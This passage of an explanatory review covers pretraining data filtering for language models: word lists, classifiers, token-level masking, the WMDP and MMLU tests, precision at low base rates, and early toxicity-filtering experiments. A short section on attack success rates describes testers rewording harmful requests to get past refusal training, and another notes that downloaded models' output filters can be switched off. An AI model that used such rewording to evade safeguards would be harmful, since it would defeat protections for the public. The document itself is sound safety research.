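# What filtering pretraining data does to a language model's values, capabilities and safety

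## What pretraining data filtering is and how its effects are measured

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected text from the corpus on which developers first train a language model. The model picks up most of its knowledge and habits from this corpus, so leaving text out can change what it knows and how it behaves. Developers filter to remove spam and duplicated pages, to make models less abusive, and to keep them from learning things that would help someone build a weapon. It is hard to tell whether filtering achieves these goals because the experiments are expensive and several of the usual test scores are easy to misread.

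### The stages of training

Training starts from a network whose parameters (adjustable numbers) are random. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, developers run a vast amount of text through the network and adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) a little better. Much of the text comes from the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. Models now often train on trillions of tokens, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Nobody can read that much, so filtering has to be automatic. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given but does not yet behave like an assistant.

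The next stage, midtraining, has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. The paper defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised material such as code, mathematics and worked instructions, mixed with ordinary text. Midtraining is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Some papers call it annealing.

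Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers they prefer. The model learns to refuse certain requests during this stage.

Developers filter data in the earlier stages of training, before post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual way of combining the two. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus. Separately, they post-trained a second copy of the model on safety principles and merged what it had learned into the final model. A filter removes material before the model learns from it, while post-training changes a model that has already learned from the corpus. Filtering only the pretraining data can therefore fail if the midtraining data contains the same material, so careful experiments filter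 both.

### What a filter is

Albalak and colleagues describe every method of data selection as two parts: a function that gives each text a number, and a rule that decides from the number what to do with the text. For a filter that removes unwanted text, let D be the corpus, s(x) a score for how strongly a text x resembles the unwanted kind, and t a threshold. The kept set is

K = { x in D : s(x) < t }

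and everything else goes. A filter for low quality often runs the other way round, scoring resemblance to good text and keeping what lies above the threshold, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used two such filters in *Deep Ignorance*, their work on biological weapons knowledge. In the first, s(x) is the number of terms in a document that appear on a list of 6,178 technical expressions, and t is two. In the second, s(x) is the probability that a trained classifier assigns to the document being unwanted, and t is 0.0105, so a document was removed if the classifier gave it even about a one per cent chance of being unwanted. Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted text but also discards more harmless text, so the choice depends on which mistake the developer would rather make.

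The unit x can be smaller than a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) score individual tokens and remove only the flagged ones, leaving the rest of the document in place.

Developers choose what s in the formula measures, and they have at least three different aims. Some want to remove toxic text (insults, hate and explicit material). Some want to remove dangerous text, which is often accurate, polite and well written. A virology paper, for example, would pass any test for rudeness or poor quality. Most want to remove low-quality text, because training on it wastes computing. A filter built to remove one of these kinds of text will remove little of the other two.

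Filtering may change what a model can do, such as explain how a virus spreads between mammals; what it tends to do (its propensity), such as answer an insult with an insult; or what it can recognise. Rathi and Radford raise this last possibility as a worry about the whole approach, because a model might need some knowledge of a harmful subject to see that a request touches on it and refuse.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering removes scientific knowledge more effectively than it removes toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests. They reason that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge, whereas a model can pick up the other tendencies from almost any text. They present this as speculation that could reconcile their results with less encouraging ones on toxic text. The *International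 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. However, O'Brien and colleagues focus on how precise the target is, while the report focuses on how broad it is. An experiment that filtered out a single narrow fact would test the two accounts against each other.

### The paired experiment

The standard way to measure a filter's effects is to train two models from scratch and keep everything the same except the filter. Comparing models that companies have released is a poor way to measure these effects, because such models differ in size, design and training as well as in data.

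O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The unfiltered model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, half of it web pages and half instructions and academic text. The filtered models had the same architecture and also trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering shrinks the corpus, and a model with less training might do worse on everything, so the researchers generally made up the difference by training the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice. For the midtraining data of one filtered model, they instead added documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. Otherwise a low score on dangerous biology might only mean that the model had trained on less science of any kind.

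Filling the gap means the experiment tests something slightly different from simple removal. It compares the original corpus with one in which some of the kept text appears twice or, in that one midtraining mix, cleared technical documents replace the removed ones. This is probably the more useful comparison for a developer, since a real training run would also fill its token budget with something.

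A filter that removes biology exams also removes practice at taking exams, so a filtered model could fail a test because it is unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, screened with the same word list. Both models gained about two percentage points on the biology test and the gap between them remained, which suggests that the filtered model does know less biology.

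Such experiments are rare because they are expensive. One run of this size took about 15,600 hours of processor time, or five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the project's pretraining came under a computing contract of $476,000. These models are small by commercial standards, and each additional filter setting needs another full run. Repeating runs is expensive too, but it shows how much results vary by chance. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, three times each with different random starting points. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between otherwise identical runs reached two points of accuracy for some corpora. A difference of a point or two between one filtered model and one unfiltered model may therefore be noise.

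Most studies use small models, which limits what they can look for. Researchers can only show that a filter removed some knowledge if the same model trained without the filter acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50% on a test of hazardous biology, then spent the rest of their budget on filtered versions. Rathi and Radford, whose models run from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. As a stand-in, they removed medical knowledge and tried to keep knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Only their largest models knew enough medicine for question-and-answer tests to show a difference.

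It is still unclear how well results from small models predict results from large ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking corpora with models of 150 million parameters picked the better of two corpora for a one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on two versions of the same web corpus, one more strictly cleared of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, changed which version performed better. Very low learning rates made the small-model rankings much more reliable. Both studies judged corpora by general performance, so they don't show whether the effects of removing a subject carry over from small models to large ones. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that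 they do, and that the effects grow as models get larger, but their largest model is still small.

### Measuring what changed

The measure that takes the least compute is loss on a chosen kind of text. Loss is the average of −log p over all the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so higher loss means worse prediction. Rathi and Radford compare loss on medical articles with loss on biology articles, aiming to raise the first without changing the second. Loss can be compared at any model size, but they call it somewhat privileged because one version of their filter acts directly on the loss for medical tokens during training. They also tested their largest models with multiple-choice questions and written answers.

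To measure toxicity, researchers usually give the model the opening of a text, let it write a continuation, and score the result automatically. The usual scorer has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that returns a number from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the scorer and found serious problems. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one scored 0.4. Jigsaw also retrained the scorer without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, so toxicity figures from different years may not be comparable even when the prompts are identical.

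Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate models. When the same scorer does both, the evaluation misses the scorer's errors. If it wrongly marks harmless sentences about gay people as toxic, the filter deletes them, the model writes fewer of them, and the evaluation records an improvement. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements.

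Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that succeed against a model trained to refuse them. Testers often disguise or reword the requests to get past the refusal training, and a judge (a person, a simple text-matching rule or another model) decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates are unsound because the rates estimate different things. If an attack works one time in ten, a study that tries it once per request will report 10%. A study that makes twenty independent tries per request and counts any success will report about 88% for the same model and attack.

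The choice of judge matters particularly for filtered models, because an attack on one can fail either because the model refuses or because it doesn't know the answer. If the model complies but gives a useless answer, a judge that checks only for refusals will count the attack as a success, while one that checks for usable harmful content will count it as a failure. The two judges could therefore rank the same pair of models in opposite order.

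*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which cost more than $200,000 to build. It has 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors to weapons knowledge, related topics and components of it, because publishing the weapons knowledge itself would defeat the test's purpose. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and found that models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after treatment to remove the knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. They take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker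 evidence of danger, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

Researchers pair WMDP with MMLU, a general exam of 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, to check that filtering left the model's other knowledge intact. The overall MMLU score can hide losses in subjects close to the filtered topic, so O'Brien and colleagues report school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects that have little to do with biology.

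Both tests are multiple choice, which can make their scores badly misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8%. That model seems to have 28 points of hazardous knowledge for a filter to remove if the baseline is blind guessing, but only about seven if the baseline is the longest-answer rule, which uses no biology. They also gave three other models the answer options without the questions. Each got more than half right, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. On the harder set of 868 that remained without those questions, the unfiltered model's score fell to 43.2%.

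Another remedy is to change how the model answers. In the ordinary format the prompt contains the question and all four options, and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format the options never appear together. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, illustrate the two with a school question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of, where the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. For the cloze version, the tester puts each word in turn after the question and records how probable the model finds it. The highest score wins:

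score(a) = ln P(a | q) / length(a)

Here q is the question and a is one candidate answer. Dividing by length keeps short answers from scoring higher merely because they have fewer tokens. The model scores each of the four options separately, so it cannot compare them and pick the longest or most carefully worded one. The format also suits base models, for which continuing a sentence is more natural than choosing a letter.

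Cloze scoring also has drawbacks. It cannot handle options such as "none of the above", and O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 biology questions that made no sense without the full list of options. It is also harder, and can understate what a model knows, because a model might recognize the right answer among four options but not find that exact phrase the most probable. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models fell to chance in the cloze format but still got about 34% right on the 868 harder questions when answering by letter, so the two figures give different impressions of how much the filter removed.

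## How a filter decides what to remove

Developers choose how to score text for removal largely by how much computing each method takes. Looking up a web address takes almost none, whereas using a large language model to assess every page of a trillion-token corpus usually takes too much to be practical. Developers therefore often run light checks on every document and use more intensive ones only on the small share that look suspicious.

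Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that it catches, and precision is the share of what it removes that really was unwanted. Researchers often combine them into one figure, F1, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### From blocked addresses to language models

The filters that need the least computation ignore the text and look only at where it came from. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how pages whose addresses appear on blacklists were dropped from FineWeb, a public web corpus, and from the training data for Meta's Llama 3 models. A blacklist can catch a good deal of pornography, but it misses abuse on ordinary sites, such as insults in the comments under a news story.

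Word-list filters check which words a document contains, but not how it uses them. Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch" in a set of historical newspapers, all referring to a female dog or another animal. C4, a web corpus used to train several Google models, excludes every document that contains even one word from a public list of obscenities. ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, excludes only documents with a high proportion of words linked to pornographic spam. Address and word lists can also delete more writing by and about some minority groups than others.

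A small text classifier learns from labelled examples which words matter and how much. The most common is fastText, which gives each word, and often each pair of neighbouring words, a short list of numbers. It averages these over the document and turns the average into a probability. It captures almost nothing about word order, but it is fast enough to run over an entire web crawl. Dolma, another public corpus, used fastText classifiers to find hateful and sexual text.

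Much of this low-compute filtering has nothing to do with harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports how much of a web crawl, measured in tokens, remains after some common cleaning steps. A fastText classifier that keeps English pages leaves 28.2%, and a rule requiring at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" leaves 50.4%. The DCLM-Baseline corpus, built by removing duplicates and then applying a fastText quality classifier, keeps only 2.1% of the original crawl. O'Brien and colleagues trained on a version of DCLM, so they were looking for dangerous biology in text that had already been heavily filtered.

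The next most compute-intensive filter is a classifier built on a small pretrained language model, often one from the BERT family. These models read a whole passage at once and are better suited to sorting text than to writing it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, describes a typical sequence in which the developers first blocked known malicious sites, then used fastText to keep English and Chinese pages, and finally used a BERT-based classifier to find content that their policies prohibit.

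Leaving the pretrained network unchanged takes less compute. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used an existing network to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trained only a simple statistical model (logistic regression) on those numbers to recognise medical documents. This classifier reached an F1 of 0.78.

Any such classifier needs labelled examples, and people are too slow to supply enough of them. Glarou and Jaggi had Qwen3-30B, a much larger language model, label 50,000 documents, taking the majority of five answers for each. On 300 documents that they had labelled by hand, the large model's F1 was 0.89. Arnett and colleagues did much the same with old books and newspapers. They had Llama 3.1 label about two million samples, then trained a small classifier called Celadon on about 640,000 of them. In both projects the large model processed only a sample.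 The small classifier takes little enough compute to run on every document, but it learns whatever mistakes the large model makes consistently.

Running a small neural classifier over a whole corpus takes little compute compared with training a language model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scored a corpus of about 1.15 trillion tokens for safety in about 579 hours of processor time. One training run by O'Brien and colleagues, on about half as many tokens, took about 27 times as many hours, though on somewhat different chips.

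The methods that use the most compute run a large language model on each document. The simplest of these requires no training. It gives the model a written description of what counts as harmful and prompts it to classify the document.

Another method, holdout loss, compares two models' losses on the same text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried it at Anthropic. They took an ordinary model and a "canary" model specialised in harmful material, and flagged documents that the canary predicted much better. In terms of loss, the score is

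s(x) = L_ordinary(x) − L_canary(x)

The canary's loss alone would be a poor guide because it is also low on any simple or repetitive text. Subtracting it from the ordinary model's loss cancels most of that effect. Chen and colleagues made one canary by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents and another by putting harmful documents in a model's prompt as examples. Both methods require running two large models on each document.

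### Why rare targets make filters imprecise

Harmful documents are a tiny part of the web, so even a good classifier is imprecise. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are harmful. A filter correctly flags 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 95,000 harmful documents and misses 5,000, but it also removes 999,000 of the 99.9 million harmless documents. Fewer than one in eleven of the removed documents is harmful.

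On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, the same filter would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. Its F1 is lower on the invented corpus, at 0.16, only because a smaller proportion of that corpus is harmful. A published F1 is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report what proportion of their test documents were harmful.

A second classifier can help by reviewing only the 1,094,000 flagged documents. These are about 1.1% of the corpus, so it can use much more compute per document. A strict reviewer might confirm the flag on 95% of the harmful documents it sees and wrongly confirm it on 5% of the harmless ones. A cautious reviewer, which clears a document only when it is very confident that the document is harmless, might confirm the flag on 99% of the harmful documents and 20% of the harmless ones.

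| Filter | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 95,000 | 999,000 | 5,000 | 9% |
| With a strict reviewer | 90,250 | 49,950 | 9,750 | 64% |
| With a cautious reviewer | 94,050 | 199,800 | 5,950 | 32% |

The strict reviewer keeps about 949,000 harmless documents that would otherwise be removed, but it nearly doubles the number of harmful ones that get through. A reviewer that can only clear documents can't raise recall, because it never sees what the first classifier missed. The two stages' recalls multiply, so if each has a recall of 0.95, the combined recall is about 0.90. The first stage should therefore catch as many harmful documents as possible, even if it also flags many harmless ones.

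A filter's false alarms tend to fall on subjects close to the one it targets. A filter for weapons biology will mostly make its mistakes on ordinary virology and immunology, so losing a million harmless documents out of 100 million could remove a large part of what the model would have learned about those subjects.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes an audit that shows how bad a filter's precision can get. The safety classifier gave each document one of six grades, and about 1% of documents got the worst, "severe". When the researchers had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, regrade 975 of these, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were web-domain registration records, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code. The figures depend on one model's judgement, but disagreement over borderline cases is unlikely to explain a gap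 this large. If the audit is right, the classifier correctly flagged fewer than three in every 10,000 documents as severe.

False alarms did little harm in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* because the project added short comments to flagged documents instead of deleting them. The audit covered only documents that the classifier had given one of its three worst grades, so it cannot show how many harmful documents the classifier passed as safe, which is the more worrying error for a safety filter.

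The right threshold depends on what developers will do with the flagged text. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier at two thresholds. To remove medical documents from the corpus, they chose a low threshold that caught 99% of them, although only 45% of the documents it flagged were medical. The threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of the medical documents in. They also wanted a set of medical documents for training the model to predict such text worse. A harmless document would do more damage in that set than if it were merely left out of the corpus, so they raised the threshold until 94% of the flagged documents were medical. At that threshold, the classifier found only 51% of the medical documents.

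### The two-stage pipeline in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues apply the word list first and then the classifier. To make the list, they had Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, read 15,231 scientific papers from the collection behind the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge and pick out technical terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The model then checked that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they compared the hazardous papers with general biology papers and kept only terms that appeared often enough in the hazardous ones.

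The resulting terms include "filoviruses" (the family that contains Ebola) but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and the names of common laboratory supplies. A single term is weak evidence, so a document goes to the classifier only if it contains at least two. About 92% of pretraining documents and 91% of midtraining documents passed without needing the classifier. Searching for fixed terms needs only ordinary processors, and without this step the classifier would have had to process about twelve times as many documents.

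In tests on scientific papers, the list had 98% recall and 58% precision. Precision fell to 44% when the researchers added web pages that Llama had labelled. It is probably lower still on the real corpus, since more than a third of the documents in the mixed test were hazardous. The list had already flagged all the web pages in the test, so the test could not reveal hazardous pages that it misses. The 98% recall is good evidence about papers but weaker evidence about forum posts or lecture notes.

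The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 documents. Most of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might learn to recognise the style of a paper and miss the same facts in a news story. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added the web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier can read 8,192 tokens at a time, so it scores longer documents in separate chunks, and the whole document is removed if any chunk is flagged.

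At the low threshold of about 0.01, the classifier cleared a little under half of the midtraining documents the word list had flagged, and the pipeline removed about 5% of the midtraining corpus. At a more conventional threshold of 0.5, it would have removed 2%. The researchers also built a stricter filter that skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags. This filter takes less compute and catches slightly more of the targeted material, but it removes nearly twice as many midtraining documents.

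Running the two-stage pipeline on both corpora added 0.83% to the computing used for training and took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The 0.83% covers everything that ran on those chips, including the labelling. About half of it went to generating the rewritten training examples, and less than a third to running ModernBERT on the flagged documents. The examples only need to be generated once, so the percentage should fall for a larger model. The extra computing is therefore not a strong argument against this kind of filter, although the estimate leaves out the experts' work on the original labelled papers.

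### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely a document used names from a list of sensitive ones. fastText needed more, and a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples needed more still. The other three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model. One prompted it with written rules about harmful content, and two used it for the comparison of losses described above.

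The researchers had no labelled documents to test on, so they had language models write some. The harmless documents were Claude's answers to chemistry and biology questions from the general exam MMLU. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions by a version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. On this test, the prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, and the fine-tuned small model had 0.94.

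Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They also tried two combinations of methods. The first also flagged documents with many sensitive names, which made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already found most of those documents. The second was a two-step filter that added the prompted classifier, the method with the best test score. Adding it made the filter worse, and models trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about the dangerous subjects than models trained with no filter.

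Chen and colleagues suggest that a high score on the test did not carry over to real web documents because they differ from the synthetic ones in the test. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that a model fine-tuned on examples can learn distinctions that the written rules leave out. They report no experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was classifying text it had generated itself.

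The apparent increase in dangerous knowledge may be noise. Even the filter eventually chosen lowered accuracy on WMDP by only about three points, and each score had a margin of 0.4. Removing hazardous documents also seems unlikely to teach a model more about hazards. It is safer to conclude that the two-step filter did nothing useful, presumably because the prompted classifier cleared documents that the small model had correctly flagged.

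Rathi and Radford give some indirect support to the first of Chen and colleagues' explanations. They trained models on data filtered by several classifiers, each set to remove exactly 20% of the tokens, and found that classifiers with better test scores made better filters. They tested the classifiers on documents from FineWeb-Edu, the educational web corpus they were filtering. Test scores seem useful when the test resembles the corpus, so anyone building a filter should probably spend money on labelling real documents before paying for a bigger classifier.

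### Filtering tokens instead of documents

All the filters described so far keep or remove whole documents, which is wasteful. Rathi and Radford classified 18% of the documents in their corpus as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. A document filter would discard the other half too. It would also leave medical tokens in many of the documents it kept, because only about 23% of all documents contained none.

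A model can learn from small fragments of text within documents. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A developer who used a document filter to remove those phrases would also have to throw away a great deal of English.

Filtering tokens requires a label for each token, and nobody has a large collection of such labels. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express another model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable subjects. The researchers took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and used one language model to describe each feature in words and another to pick out the medical ones. After they discarded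 features with unreliable descriptions, about 600 remained.

They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average). They required two because a single feature might be poorly described, or so general that it also responds to biochemistry. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens were added. The aim is to label a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", and not just its last word.

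Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the full corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from it. A standard language model reads from left to right, but a word's meaning can depend on what follows it. "Virus", for example, may be a medical term or a computer security term. The researchers therefore trained two small models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined internal states.

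A pair of such models with 61 million parameters each reached a combined F1 of 0.880 on web text. ModernBERT-Large, with more than three times as many parameters as the pair, reached 0.812. The final version used a pair of 224-million-parameter models and scored 0.894. The small models probably did well because the researchers had trained them on the same kind of educational text as the text being filtered.

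Once the classifier has flagged the tokens, there are two ways to keep the model from learning them. In loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token but gets no training signal from having to predict it. If m_i is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, training minimises

L = − Σ m_i · log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

The flagged words still appear in the context (x_1 to x_{i−1}) for later predictions. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about a medical term from the ordinary words that follow it. Rathi and Radford's alternative, called removal, also masks the loss on each flagged token but replaces the token with a special placeholder. The model then never sees the flagged word, but it trains on sentences with missing words.

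To compare token and document filtering fairly, researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on data filtered at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then compared pairs of models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, which they treated as a sign that the filters had equal recall. The token-filtered models were consistently better at predicting biology text, which the filter was supposed to spare, so removing tokens did less unintended damage than removing documents.

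The advantage of token filtering probably depends on the documents. When Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt the token filter, they found that 71% of the tokens were medical in documents like the ones their own classifier was most confident about. A clinical paper has less non-medical text to keep than a news story with two paragraphs about a disease. Token filtering also requires running a classifier on the full text of every document, so it loses some of the computation saved by using a word list.

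Token filtering would be inexact even with perfect labels, because the classifier identifies tokens about a subject, and those are not always the tokens a model learns the ability from. Some text may improve a model's medical reasoning without mentioning medicine. Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, suggest directly estimating how much each piece of text contributes to an unwanted ability, but neither group tried it.

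### What happens when the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens, and the autoencoder's labels contain mistakes of their own. To see how much errors matter, the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and trained new models on the results. If a classifier has accuracy a and a share r of its decisions is flipped, the new error rate is

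e = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping one in twenty of a filter's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 15%. Increases of this size made filtering much less effective. Further errors made less difference when the error rate was already high, because most of the benefit had already been lost.

Random flips may be a harsher test than real mistakes because they let through clear-cut medical text that an ordinary classifier would rarely miss. They may also be a gentler test because they are spread evenly over the corpus. A real classifier tends to repeat the same mistake, for example by missing a whole subfield or everything written in an unfamiliar style. A model could then learn that part of the subject with little interference from the filter.

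A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold and remove far more text. This removes nearly all the unwanted material and much of the harmless material too, but Rathi and Radford found that large enough models could still learn the retained subjects from what was left. Their more aggressive filters did make models somewhat worse at everything, so the method suits developers with computing power and text to spare.

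Coarse labels were less of a problem than wrong ones. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of the sentence or document it came from. Token classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse than those trained on the autoencoder's labels. In another experiment, the researchers trained larger token and document classifiers on poor labels from a 13-million-parameter model. The token classifier did better than the model that produced its labels, while the document classifier did consistently worse. This gives token filtering another advantage in subjects where good labels are scarce.

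All these experiments used labelling models far more capable than the ones being trained. Rathi and Radford warn that it will be harder to find such comparatively strong labelling models as the models being trained grow, and a developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger model to use for labelling.

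## Removing toxic text and unsafe images

In several of the earliest controlled experiments on filtering, reducing the amount of toxic text in the training data made models write less of it, but never stopped them entirely. Strict filtering also made the models worse at other things, including recognising toxicity.

### Early experiments with toxic text

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wanted to catch hateful documents that contain no slurs or obscenities. They wrote short "trigger phrases" typical of the rhetoric they hoped to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American", and appended each phrase to the opening of every document. A model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the unfiltered text, then calculated how likely the phrase was at that point. For a document d and a set of phrases T, the score is

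s(d) = max over t in T of log p(t | d)

A hateful slogan is more likely to follow a hateful article than a recipe, so a high score suggests that the document expresses similar views. The researchers first filtered the corpus with an ordinary word list, then removed every document that scored above −4. This left the corpus 3.7% smaller than the original.

Eleven of the researchers' colleagues read a sample of documents and judged that only 9.4% of those the filter had marked for removal were harmful, while 83% were harmless. Another 5.9% discussed hateful views neutrally or argued against them. One of the removed pages was a set of house rules for civil commenting. They also judged 0.66% of the kept documents harmful. If those shares held across the whole corpus, the filter caught only about a third of the harmful documents.

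Even this crude filter changed what models wrote. Ngo and colleagues trained models of 355 million parameters and measured their maximum toxicity, which is based on Perspective's scores for a model's worst continuations. It was 0.93 without filtering, 0.88 with the word list alone and 0.78 with both filters. Training the word-list model further on the fully filtered text lowered it to 0.80, almost as low as training on that text from the start.

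The side effects are harder to interpret. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.2% with the word list but was 67.5% with both the word list and the trigger-phrase filter. This is odd because the second corpus is the first with more documents removed. The trigger-phrase filter may have removed text that lowered the model's accuracy, or one of the training runs may have turned out unusually well or badly.

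Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind filtered much more heavily in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They made versions of C4 by removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on them. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Each model wrote 25 continuations per opening, and the researchers counted how often at least one scored above 0.5.

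| Threshold | Documents kept | At least one toxic continuation, toxic openings | At least one toxic continuation, other openings | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 34.9% |

As with repeated attack attempts, these rates are much higher than the rate for a single continuation. If every toxic opening carried the same risk and the attempts were independent, a rate of P over 25 attempts would correspond to a rate per attempt of

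p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/25)

This gives 7.8% for the unfiltered model and 2.1% for the most heavily filtered one, a fall of nearly three quarters. These figures are rough because real openings differ in risk.

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the output, which makes their human ratings of 300 continuations from each model a useful check. The raters also found the filtered models less toxic. But after strong filtering, they judged most of the continuations with very high Perspective scores to be harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay", compared with 4% for the unfiltered model. Perspective's mistakes therefore made up a growing share of the measured toxicity, and lowering the score further might not have made the output less toxic to a human reader.

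The strictest filter left the model about as good at predicting ordinary web text as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. It also rose more on text by and about some minority groups. A toxicity detector trained on the models' internal states had an F1 of 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the strictly filtered one. People saw little difference in the grammar or coherence of the models' writing.

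The filters had these side effects partly because they removed so much harmless text. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective, partly because C4's makers had already filtered it with a word list. Even the mildest of the three filters removed about 25 times that many documents.

Filtering the model's output worked better in this study than filtering its training data. Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier to check up to four continuations from the unfiltered model and returned the first one it rated as clearly harmless. The model then produced at least one toxic continuation for 31% of toxic openings and 5% of the others. Both rates were lower than with the strictest data filter, and the model needed no retraining. Combining the two methods cut the rates to 8% and 1%. However, anyone who has downloaded the model can easily switch off an output filter,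 which is an argument for changing the training data as well.

### Producing toxicity and recognising it

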